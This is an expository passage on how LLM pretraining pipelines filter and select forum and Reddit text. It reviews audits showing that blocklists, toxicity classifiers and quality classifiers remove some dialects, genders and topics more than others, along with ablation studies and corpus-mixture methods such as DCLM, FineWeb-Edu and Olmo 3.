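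A reply loses part of its value as training text when separated from the claim it answers. Suppose one person writes that a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting, and another replies, "Not if it's normal wear and tear." In a thread, the model has to predict the correction from the mistake. If the posts are separated, the correction follows either nothing or the end of an unrelated document, so the model can learn that people write such sentences but not what prompts them. It also gets no training in recognizing whether an objection answers the point or whether the first person then gave way.

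The loss of factual knowledge is probably smaller. A reply of at least 500 characters often repeats enough of the subject to make sense alone, and the minimum length removes most of the replies that do not. This may be one reason models trained on single posts did so well on tests of knowledge and common sense.

According to Soldaini and colleagues, Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread when it prepared the training data for OPT, a model it released in 2022. This kept each remaining reply with the comment it answered, but they report that it reduced the Reddit data by 66%.

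The format experiment also does not show whether Reddit text was worth including. The Dolma team left Reddit out when it compared different mixtures of its sources, because that part of the corpus was not ready.

### Reasons for filtering more or less

Three well-known decisions from 2020 to 2023 show how far developers disagreed about filtering. When Google researchers described C4 in 2020, they justified their cleaning mainly by usefulness. They listed offensive language, placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with their intended tasks, and they used a blocklist to remove the offensive language.

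DeepMind rejected word lists for Gopher in 2021, citing the finding by Dodge and colleagues that such lists disproportionately remove harmless text associated with minorities. Instead it used SafeSearch, Google's filter for keeping explicit results out of its search engine. SafeSearch detects pornography and graphic violence, so a thread full of ordinary insults would normally pass. DeepMind's choice therefore changed what counted as harmful as well as how to detect it.

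Meta decided in 2023 not to filter Llama 2's corpus for toxicity. It argued that the model would be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data. It also expected the unfiltered model to need fewer examples during safety training. Meta accepted that this made the base model riskier, and warned developers not to deploy it without substantial safety training. The decision makes sense only if that training works well, and it leaves people who use the base model directly with little protection.

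Soldaini and colleagues filtered web text to make toxic generation less likely. In their ablation, a very strict threshold of 0.0004 generally gave better test results than 0.4, but it removed around 30% of the text, which would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. They therefore used 0.4 and planned to start with more web pages next time so that they could filter more strictly.

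Most of what the strict threshold removed had scored below 0.4, and much of it close to zero. Those sentences may have been poor training text for reasons that have little to do with toxicity, so this result does not show that toxic text makes models less knowledgeable.

### Forum text in reports from 2025 and 2026

Some developers still remove profanity with word lists. *From Data to Device*, the 2026 report on a German-first model, describes removing profane content from 107 Common Crawl snapshots with rules and word lists. The same stage removes text in other languages and text with little information. This treats swearing as a quality problem, much as C4's developers did, and it applies to forum pages as well as other pages.

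Ai2 has moved away from using Reddit as a separate pretraining source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, lists the seven sources behind OLMo 2, the successor to the models Ai2 trained on Dolma. Five of the seven came from Dolma, but none is Reddit. This may be partly because Pushshift stopped distributing its Reddit archive after Reddit changed its terms. For web pages, OLMo 2 used a collection that keeps only the top 10% by quality-classifier score, although the Dolma team chose not to use such classifiers.

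*Olmo 3* (December 2025) describes Dolma 3, a pretraining corpus of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematical text and Wikipedia. Forum threads can enter it as web pages, but they have no separate pipeline with its own rules on votes or length. Ai2 sorted the web pages into 24 topics and then by quality within each topic. To decide how much of each topic to use, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted test results from the proportions. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and software. It improved the average result compared with the natural proportions, though results on 13 of 54 tasks were slightly worse.

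Ai2 also repeated the best pages, in addition to deleting the worst. In one example from the report, it would discard the bottom 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times. A thread's influence on the model thus depends on its subject and its quality score. For example, the training data could include a well-rated thread about a compiler error several times and omit a thread about a family quarrel.

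Ai2 did use Reddit text later, in rewritten form. After the main pretraining run, it trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text. For this stage, it chose academically relevant Reddit communities and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of opening posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. This produced 21.6 billion tokens, of which Ai2 used 5.9 billion.

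*Olmo 3* reports a test of this material that compared two short training runs of 10 billion tokens, one on web pages alone and the other on half web pages and half Reddit questions. The questions raised scores on MMLU by 3 points and on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and technology by just over 2. Forum knowledge may explain little of this gain. In a similar trial, question-and-answer pairs that NVIDIA had generated from ordinary web text raised scores on the same group of tests by 1.9 points, which suggests that much of the gain comes from practice with questions. Unlike Dolma's single posts, the Reddit questions keep an answer together with the post that prompted it, but the multiple-choice format preserves little of the tone or the argument.

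Conversation may matter more for other abilities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study in which Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's answers. They sampled 5.68 million of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion documents across 576 categories and estimated each category's influence on four tests.

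Olmo 3's performance on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and motives, depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support, and question-and-answer threads. Dialogue-rich text had more influence on the two reasoning tests than on the two knowledge tests. If these results hold, a developer who chooses text mainly by its effect on knowledge tests could undervalue forum discussion.

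The evidence on forums is still indirect. Matlin and Chakraborty checked their estimates on literature by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents, and its SocialIQA score fell further than when they removed random literature documents. They did not run this check on question-and-answer threads, so only the estimate is available for those.

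## Audits of what filters remove

Developers rarely publish the text that their filters reject, so outside researchers have audited the filters, usually by running a copy of a filter on a sample of web text and counting what it removes. Most of these audits examine whose writing a filter removes, or which groups of people the removed text mentions. Others estimate how much harmful text remains.

None of the audits examined forum text separately. Most used ordinary web pages, where discussion of every kind makes up perhaps a tenth of the text, and one used school newspapers. Their removal rates also do not measure how losing the text affects a model.

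### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that differed only in skipping the blocklist, so every page found only in that version was one the blocklist had removed. They drew 100,000 of these pages at random and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters. The program counted the words on each page, gave less weight to words that are common everywhere, and grouped pages with similar counts.

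Sixteen of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. A false match removes a whole page from C4, but the list's compilers originally wrote it to keep bad words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false match removes only one suggestion.

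The clusters are not enough to tell what share of the removed text was offensive, because each is labeled by its main subject. A sexual cluster may include some sex education, and a medical one may include some abuse. To estimate the overall share, people would have to read a random sample of everything the list removed, but the team read pages only for two identity terms.

It chose those terms after testing 22 word patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern, it calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

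PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

The result is zero if the list removes pages with the term at the same rate as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientations had the highest values, much higher than terms for race and ethnicity.

The team then read random samples of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", apparently 50 for each word. It judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% and from 24% to 50%, respectively. Most of these pages were therefore the kind Google wanted to exclude. The word "sex" is on the list, so if the program treats a hyphen as a word break, it could remove a page just for mentioning same-sex marriage.

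The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model Google trained on C4. Google derived T5's tokens from the filtered text, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Web pages seldom identify their authors' backgrounds, so Dodge and colleagues measured dialect instead. They used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, the tweets' locations, and census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a page is to be in African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or other English, and the team assigned each page to the most likely category.

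The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. These rates are not exact, since they imply that the list removed about 6.3% of all pages, while the sizes of the two corpora imply 7.6%. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between dialects.

However, C4 would have contained very little African American English even without the blocklist. The dialect accounted for 0.07% of pages after filtering, or about 255,000 pages. The removal rate implies that it accounted for about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, or roughly 440,000 pages. An earlier step may have contributed to the shortage, because C4 keeps a page only if a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is English.

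Part of the 42% may also come from the way the team measured dialect. The blocklist includes a variant of a racist slur that some Black Americans use among themselves. For a model trained on tweets, that word is probably strong evidence of African American English, so the model would tend to assign pages that the list removes to that dialect. Tweets are also shorter and more casual than most web pages. The safest conclusion is that the list disproportionately removes writing that resembles the tweets of Black Americans. Forum posts are more like tweets in style than most web pages are, so the effect on forums could be larger, but the audit did not test them separately.

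That word is a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group now use themselves. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A blocklist can't take the speaker into account, and a classifier can only guess at the speaker's identity from clues in the text.

The same problem affects words for gay and transgender people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of it. Draetta and colleagues found that automated systems misclassified slurs that queer speakers had reclaimed, and Dorn and colleagues found that such systems did worst on texts by the people they were meant to protect. In Stranisci and colleagues' own sample, automated systems flagged a sentence describing "a blonde baby dyke" as one of a story's most compelling characters, which human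 annotators would have kept.

Toxicity classifiers can be biased against a dialect even when they don't use a list of banned words. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites a study by Sap and colleagues in which Perspective API's scores matched the attitudes of conservative white women annotators, who tended to rate African American dialects as more toxic.

### Quality classifiers and the subjects they favour

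A quality classifier can also remove some people's writing more often than others', because it learns from examples that particular kinds of people wrote. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested this with its copy of GPT-3's classifier. The team collected 910,000 articles that student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019, then matched each school's average score with data on the surrounding area. Because students wrote all the articles for similar outlets, the comparison is fairer than one between unrelated websites.

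Scores were higher where more adults had degrees (a correlation of 0.30) and where homes cost more (0.27). They were lower in rural counties (−0.30) and in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 (−0.33). Because wealth, education and urban location are correlated, the team also ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

Each effect was small. A school's average score rose by about one percentage point if local home values doubled, if the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points, or if the urban share of the population rose by 14 points. Together, the factors in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

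But small effects can add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another is in a county that is 80% rural, in an area where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between their articles' scores. GPT-3's random draw would enlarge the relative difference, since an article that scores 0.50 has a 2.6% chance of being kept and one that scores 0.39 has a 1.4% chance.

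An article's score depended more on its subject than on its school's location. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "you" or a similar pronoun lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

Forum replies are usually short and often address someone directly. If the same relationship between length and score held for them, a reply one-eighth as long as an article would score about 26 points lower because of its length alone. This is only a rough indication, since the researchers caution that their findings may not apply to social media.

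The scores also had little to do with accuracy. The team compared 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no difference in their scores. It also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and the essay question predicted them much better. Essays about misleading advertisements scored higher than essays about group travel, a topic that invited personal stories. Forum posts based on personal experience might also score lower.

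In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers favour certain subjects across the web. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the site's creator, and automatically extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters on one other page from each site: five quality-scoring methods, Gopher's heuristic rules and four language detectors.

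For each quality method, the team identified which pages a developer would keep by taking only the top-scoring tenth, and which they would lose by dropping the bottom tenth. It sorted the sites into 50 subjects. If subject did not affect the scores, about 10% of the pages on each subject would be in the top tenth and about 10% in the bottom tenth. The table lists the subjects whose shares were furthest above 10%.

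| Examples of good text | Largest share in the top tenth | Largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
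| Wikipedia, scored by perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. What a classifier favors depends on its scoring method as well as its examples. The rankings of subjects from the two methods that used Wikipedia alone had a correlation of only 0.38, although both methods should in theory measure similarity to an encyclopedia. The perplexity ranking was much closer to a language detector's ranking, with a correlation of 0.86.

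Scores also varied by occupation. The classifier modelled on GPT-3's put 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A home inspector could explain, for example, why a lamp socket is still live with the switch off. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality methods.

Of the 50 subjects, blogs are probably the closest in style to forum discussion. Three of the quality classifiers put 16% to 21% of blog pages in the bottom tenth. But Gopher's rules removed only 19% of blog pages, compared with about 28% of all pages, and the fastText language detector put 22% of blog pages in its top tenth. Classifiers that learn from edited text therefore often penalise informal writing, but filters as a whole do not.

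Lucy and colleagues found that the filters generally removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford to have someone edit their pages. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many of them sold products.

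Location had the largest effect on the language detectors. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained foreign names that the detector misclassified as non-English text. Either feature could cause a detector to remove an English-language forum for people living abroad.

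*AboutMe*'s method is not well suited to forums. It links a page to the person who describes the site, but a forum's owner writes very little of its text. *AboutMe* also tested each filter separately, whereas developers use several in sequence. Its results are best read as evidence of the direction in which each filter changes a corpus.

### Mentions of men and women

Audits can reach different results because their samples differ, so it helps to run competing filters on the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed 55 technical reports, also compared seven filters this way. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used a program to find people's names and match them with entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and ethnic group.

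The samples averaged 128,025 mentions of identifiable people each. The team divided these people into Western and "post-colonial" men and women. "Post-colonial" covered people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
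|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list (C4's blocklist) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier used on *The Pile* | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
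| Quality classifier, WebText examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the opposite. For instance, C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, whereas the WebText classifier removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively.

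The quality classifiers also removed far more text overall, partly because the test applied them to whole documents and the other filters to single sentences. C4's list would have removed more mentions if the team had applied it to whole pages, as Google did. The quality classifiers' removal rates also depend on where a developer sets the cut-off. Still, the gap between less than 5% and as much as 45% suggests that quality filtering has more influence on which people a corpus mentions.

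The filters' effect on the balance between men and women confirms this. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, they would account for 21.2% after C4's word list and 24.7% after the WebText classifier. The word list removes women's mentions at nearly twice the rate of men's, but it removes so few mentions that the balance barely changes. The WebText classifier raises women's share by 3.2 percentage points, though nobody designed it to do so.

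Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the occupations of people whom the harm filters removed. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Among the post-colonial women removed, "model" entered the top five. Much of the gap between men and women may therefore come from sexual text. A developer may be happy to lose that text, but would also lose other writing about the same women.

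The word matches show how crude the lists can be. "Dick" was among the most frequent matches for C4's list. Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of these matches probably referred to men called Dick. Frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "of white" and "married to", a phrase that is common in biographies and would be common on a genealogy forum.

### Disagreement between filters and human readers

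The three toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that the fastText classifier flagged. Two developers could therefore both report removing "toxic text" but have removed largely different sentences.

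Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters (C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) with one another, with three guardrails (Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) and with human readers. A guardrail is a model that checks an AI assistant's inputs or outputs and blocks any it classes as unsafe. The team analysed sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin, sampled from 102,727 Common Crawl documents.

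Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These percentages are much higher than the 2% to 4% in the earlier audit because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

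These figures therefore measure how often the word list was among the filters responsible for a removal, not how often filters remove mentions of transgender people. If filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and the word list flags eight of those 10, its rate is 80%. If filters flag 300 of 1,000 sentences about another group and the word list flags 150 of those, its rate is only 50%, although the filters remove far more text about the second group.

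The comparison suggests that the bias depends on the filter. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5% of the transgender mentions and 23.0% of the cisgender ones, and the Hatebase list also flagged transgender mentions at a lower rate. The guardrails, like C4's list, flagged transgender mentions at a higher rate. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68.3% of the transgender mentions and 43.6% of the cisgender ones. If a developer uses a list like C4's before pretraining and a guardrail with a similar bias afterwards, the same subjects may be affected twice.

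The most extreme result was for Central America. Of the already flagged sentences that mentioned the region, C4's list flagged 99.3% and Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Such a high rate for C4's list suggests that most of these sentences came from one kind of page, perhaps pornography, so it is weak evidence about how the list treats ordinary writing about the region.

The team compared the filters with human judgement by having two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. They wanted to keep another 54 for the political views expressed in them.

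One of the practical sentences explained how someone examines a wart by scraping off some rough skin. Dolma's classifier was the only filter to flag it. The sentence is unpleasant to read, but a person might look for this kind of detail on a health forum.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general, because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. When one system flags a sentence and another passes it, a reader has to disagree with one of them. Sentences that every system flags, which are more likely to be plainly harmful, would have been less common in the sample than in the full set.

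Two readers are also too few to represent the range of human opinion. They agreed on 85% of decisions, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.46. They judged sentences in isolation, and context could have changed some decisions in either direction, as it did in the earlier experiments with Reddit replies.

The students judged harm rather than usefulness. They would have kept an escort agency's advertisement because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, although many developers would remove it as spam. None of the four filters flagged that advertisement or one for cannabis sweets. Filters built to detect slurs and sexual words can let through a lot of advertising, so developers need other methods to remove spam.

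### Harmful text that filters leave behind

Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. MD-Judge classed 2,948 of them (1.1%) as toxic or demeaning to a group. Some of these will be false alarms, since the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. The other two guardrails mostly reported different problems. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's warnings, for example, concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect.

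Quality filtering is not a reliable substitute for toxicity filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked whether quality filters also removed the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The WebText classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common in the remaining text than in the original. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15% of all sentences and less than 10% of the flagged ones.

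An earlier audit, *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), found that perplexity filtering is better at removing sexual text than hate speech. It analysed 5.8 million English pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl snapshot, searching for sexual words and using a word list and two classifiers to detect hate speech. It then divided the pages into three equal groups by how closely they resembled Wikipedia.

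Pages with at least three matches for sexual terms made up 3.11% of the least Wikipedia-like third and 0.42% of the most Wikipedia-like third. The relative differences for hate speech were much smaller. The word list flagged 8.26% of the least Wikipedia-like third and 6.19% of the most Wikipedia-like third, while one classifier flagged 5.09% and 3.47%. The other classifier flagged slightly more of the most Wikipedia-like third, at 5.77% compared with 5.66%. People can express contempt for a group in fluent, grammatical prose, which a simple language model may score much like an encyclopedia article.

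The hate-speech figures are an uncertain guide to how much actual hate speech any filter would leave, because the detectors made different kinds of mistakes. Requiring only one matching term would have flagged 17.8% of all pages, so the researchers required three. One classifier picked up debates about racial supremacy as well as racist text, and the other often flagged pornography that described violence against ethnic groups.

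In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmful text from discussion of harmful subjects. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web corpus. For example, a page that encouraged self-harm would count as "toxic", and one about preventing it as "topical". The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | All toxic pages | Toxic sexual pages | Toxic pages with hate or violence | All topical pages |
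|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 10.6% |

Toxic sexual text was much rarer in the filtered corpora than in Common Crawl, but hate and violence were no rarer. The filtered corpora also had a larger share of topical pages, mainly because they contained more news, health and legal pages and fewer shopping pages. Filtering can therefore raise the proportion of serious writing about a sensitive subject even if it wrongly removes some of that writing.

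These are not removal rates, because the three samples started from different pages. The labels are also less reliable for hate than for sexual text. On 491 expert-labelled test pages, the method found only 61% of the pages with hate or violence, and 27% of those it flagged were false alarms. It often confused reports of hateful acts with support for them. About 9% of the test pages were toxic for hate or violence, compared with perhaps 0.3% of the corpora, so false alarms could make up a much larger share of the corpus results, and the small differences between 0.2% and 0.3% mean very little.

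*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also notes that toxic text remains after developers filter by web address and banned words. It proposes a safety report card for every corpus, giving the distribution of safety scores and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. These report cards would make corpora easier to compare, but phrase counts, like blocklists, don't account for context.

Even a label that accounts for intent can be too broad for a forum page. One of Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic ideological content is a Reddit thread whose URL includes the words "genuine question", "conservatives" and an expletive. Because their method labels whole pages, a filter based on it would also remove any replies that calmly disputed the question's premise.

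## Experiments on quality classifiers and what models know

Removing a thread costs a model little if other pages teach the same things. Ablations can test whether they do.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each in what was, to their knowledge, the largest published experiment of its kind. They trained each model on a version of C4 or *The Pile* with one feature changed: the year of the crawl, the strictness of a filter, or the sources included. They deduplicated both corpora first and used C4 without its blocklist.

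### One classifier at four cut-offs

The team used the classifier that Google had used to filter training data for GLaM and PaLM. Like GPT-3's classifier, it works on word counts. Its good examples were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and it scores each page from 0 (very like them) to 1 (very unlike them). The team trained four models on C4, removing the pages that scored above 0.975 for the first, 0.95 for the second, 0.9 for the third and 0.7 for the fourth. For contrast, it trained another model on C4 without the pages that most resembled the good examples.

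The team then trained every model further on the same set of questions and answers, and tested it on nearly 30 sets. The score measured how much the words of a model's answer overlapped with those of a reference answer. The table shows the change in score relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Share of C4 kept | Average | Academic | Biomedical | Common sense | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
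| 91% | +2.5% | +6.4% | +6.1% | +4.7% | +1.2% | −2.2% |
| 84% | +1.0% | −0.3% | +3.7% | +3.2% | −1.2% | −4.0% |
| 73% | +1.2% | +1.0% | +1.8% | +1.9% | −0.3% | −3.5% |
| 46% | +0.7% | +0.8% | +1.7% | +2.0% | −1.2% | −6.7% |
| 73%, without the best-scoring pages | −3.1% | −2.7% | −2.2% | +1.2% | −5.0% | +2.1% |

The mildest filter gave the best average, and the strictest lost most of that gain. Either the strictest filter's choice of pages or the repetition of those pages in training could explain the smaller gain. All the models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without its blocklist, and the strictest filter kept 46% of the corpus, so that model must have trained on each page about twice.

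The classifier's scores did not predict where models would improve. It gave medical papers, academic papers and code in *The Pile* low scores, yet performance on academic and biomedical questions improved the most at the mildest cut-off. Books scored high, but performance on the Books questions fell at every cut-off. The Books results are a poor guide to what models learn from books, however, because they rest on a single test about stories, and scores on that test rose by 1.0% when the team removed all the books from *The Pile*.

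The quality filters also raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. Longpre and colleagues measured this by having each model continue prompts, some toxic and some naming a gender, race or religion, and counting the continuations that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more. One possible cause is that toxic documents in these corpora tended to score higher for quality than non-toxic ones, perhaps because carefully edited books can contain swearing and sex.

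However, removing the best-scoring pages also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. When two opposite filters have the same effect, the baseline model may have scored low by chance. The paper gives two sets of results for unfiltered C4, one for the quality experiments and one for the toxicity experiments. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxic share was 3.4% in the first set and 3.9% in the second. With the second set as the baseline, the rise for the strictest quality filter shrinks from 9.6% to about 4%. Changing the baseline barely affects another result, a gain of up to 1.8% in toxicity identification.

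The team trained each version only once, so small differences in either direction mean little. The safest reading is that mild quality filtering helped with most questions but did not make the models less toxic. Toxicity filters made them less toxic but worse at answering most questions.

### Taking out the social sources

Longpre and colleagues also sorted the 22 sources of *The Pile* into nine groups and trained a model without each group in turn. The "social" group made up about 1% of the data. Without it, the average score on questions rose by 0.4%, toxicity identification by 0.1% and toxic generation by 0.4%.

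These figures are weak evidence about forums, because Hacker News is the only forum in the group. The other five sources are Ubuntu support chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, film subtitles, and YouTube subtitles. StackExchange was grouped with code and mathematics instead. *The Pile* has no separate collection of Reddit comments, and any forum pages from Common Crawl stayed in. The training data without "social" text therefore still contained a good deal of discussion.

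A cut of 1% is also too small for this experiment to detect. Common-sense scores fell whichever group the team removed, including by 3.5% without the social sources, 2.6% without legal texts and 5.9% without medical papers. The drop without social sources is therefore little evidence that conversation teaches common sense. The model trained on everything may just have done unusually well on those questions.

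Removing the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the corpus, caused the largest loss, lowering the average by 4.8%. Some of those pages were forum threads, but it is unknown how much of the loss was due to them. The team advised including as many sources as possible, even ones that seem to have little to do with the intended use.

### Two later definitions of quality

Since 2024, many developers have used classifiers with narrower definitions of a good page. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, was trained on Llama 3's grades for educational value. Those grades may be generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 pages by the same instructions, with three students to a page, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's on the five-point scale. These were pages whose scores had changed most when rewritten in Wikipedia's style, so the gap on ordinary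 pages could be smaller.

The other classifier comes from DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a project for comparing ways to filter Common Crawl. It is a fastText model that classifies text by its words and pairs of words. Its training examples of good text come from two collections, OpenHermes and ELI5. OpenHermes consists mostly of GPT-4's responses to instructions. ELI5 contains questions and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

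Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and by format, and measured how each quality classifier changed the mix. They used each classifier to pick the best-scoring 30 billion tokens from their 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text.

| Format | Before selection | FineWeb-Edu's selection | DCLM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
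| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

The DCLM classifier kept far more forum text than the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Discussion of all kinds made up 15.0% of DCLM's selection and 5.6% of FineWeb-Edu's. Since each classifier kept only about 15% of the text, these shares imply that DCLM kept about 22% of the text from comment sections and discussion forums, while FineWeb-Edu kept about 8%. For question-and-answer forums, the figures are nearly half and about 22%. DCLM also kept more of the spam, about 10% compared with 3%.

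Within a forum, both classifiers probably favour long, patient answers to clear questions, which resemble lessons, replies on ELI5 and responses from GPT-4. In the lamp thread, the calm argument about switches would be the best candidate if it were separated from the other posts. A reply that corrects a mistake in eight words gives either classifier little text to judge, and neither checks whether an answer is right.

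A text's subject also affects its chance of being selected. Home and hobbies, the topic that covers home improvement, fell from 5.9% of the text to 3.0% in FineWeb-Edu's selection and 2.4% in DCLM's, so the lamp thread would start at a disadvantage under either classifier. Threads about family and friends would fare worse under FineWeb-Edu, which cut "social life" from 4.8% to 1.3%, than under DCLM, which cut it only to 4.4%. DCLM raised the share of text about games.

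To compare the selections, Wettig and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each. Average scores over nine tests were 51.6 for text chosen at random from the cleaned corpus, 54.2 for FineWeb-Edu's selection and 55.1 for DCLM's. These models were very weak by 2026 standards. The best scored 34.3 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. But the results help explain why developers adopted such classifiers, and they show that a selection with plenty of discussion can do well.

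They do not show that the discussion was the reason. The team also built selections that matched each classifier's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category. Matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions gave an average of 53.8, or 84% of that classifier's gain. Matching DCLM's gave 52.8, only 35% of its gain. FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore came mostly from its mix of categories, while DCLM's came mostly from which pages it chose within each category. FineWeb-Edu may therefore reject a good thread largely because it is a thread about a hobby.

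### Choosing the mixture directly

If most of a classifier's benefit can come from the mix of topics and formats it selects, a developer could set that mix directly. Wettig and colleagues did this by training tiny models on random mixtures and using the results to predict how other mixtures would perform on tests. Ai2 later used a similar method for Olmo 3. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each for formats and another 512 for topics. They then searched for the format mixture and the topic mixture with the best predicted results, and multiplied the two sets of proportions together.

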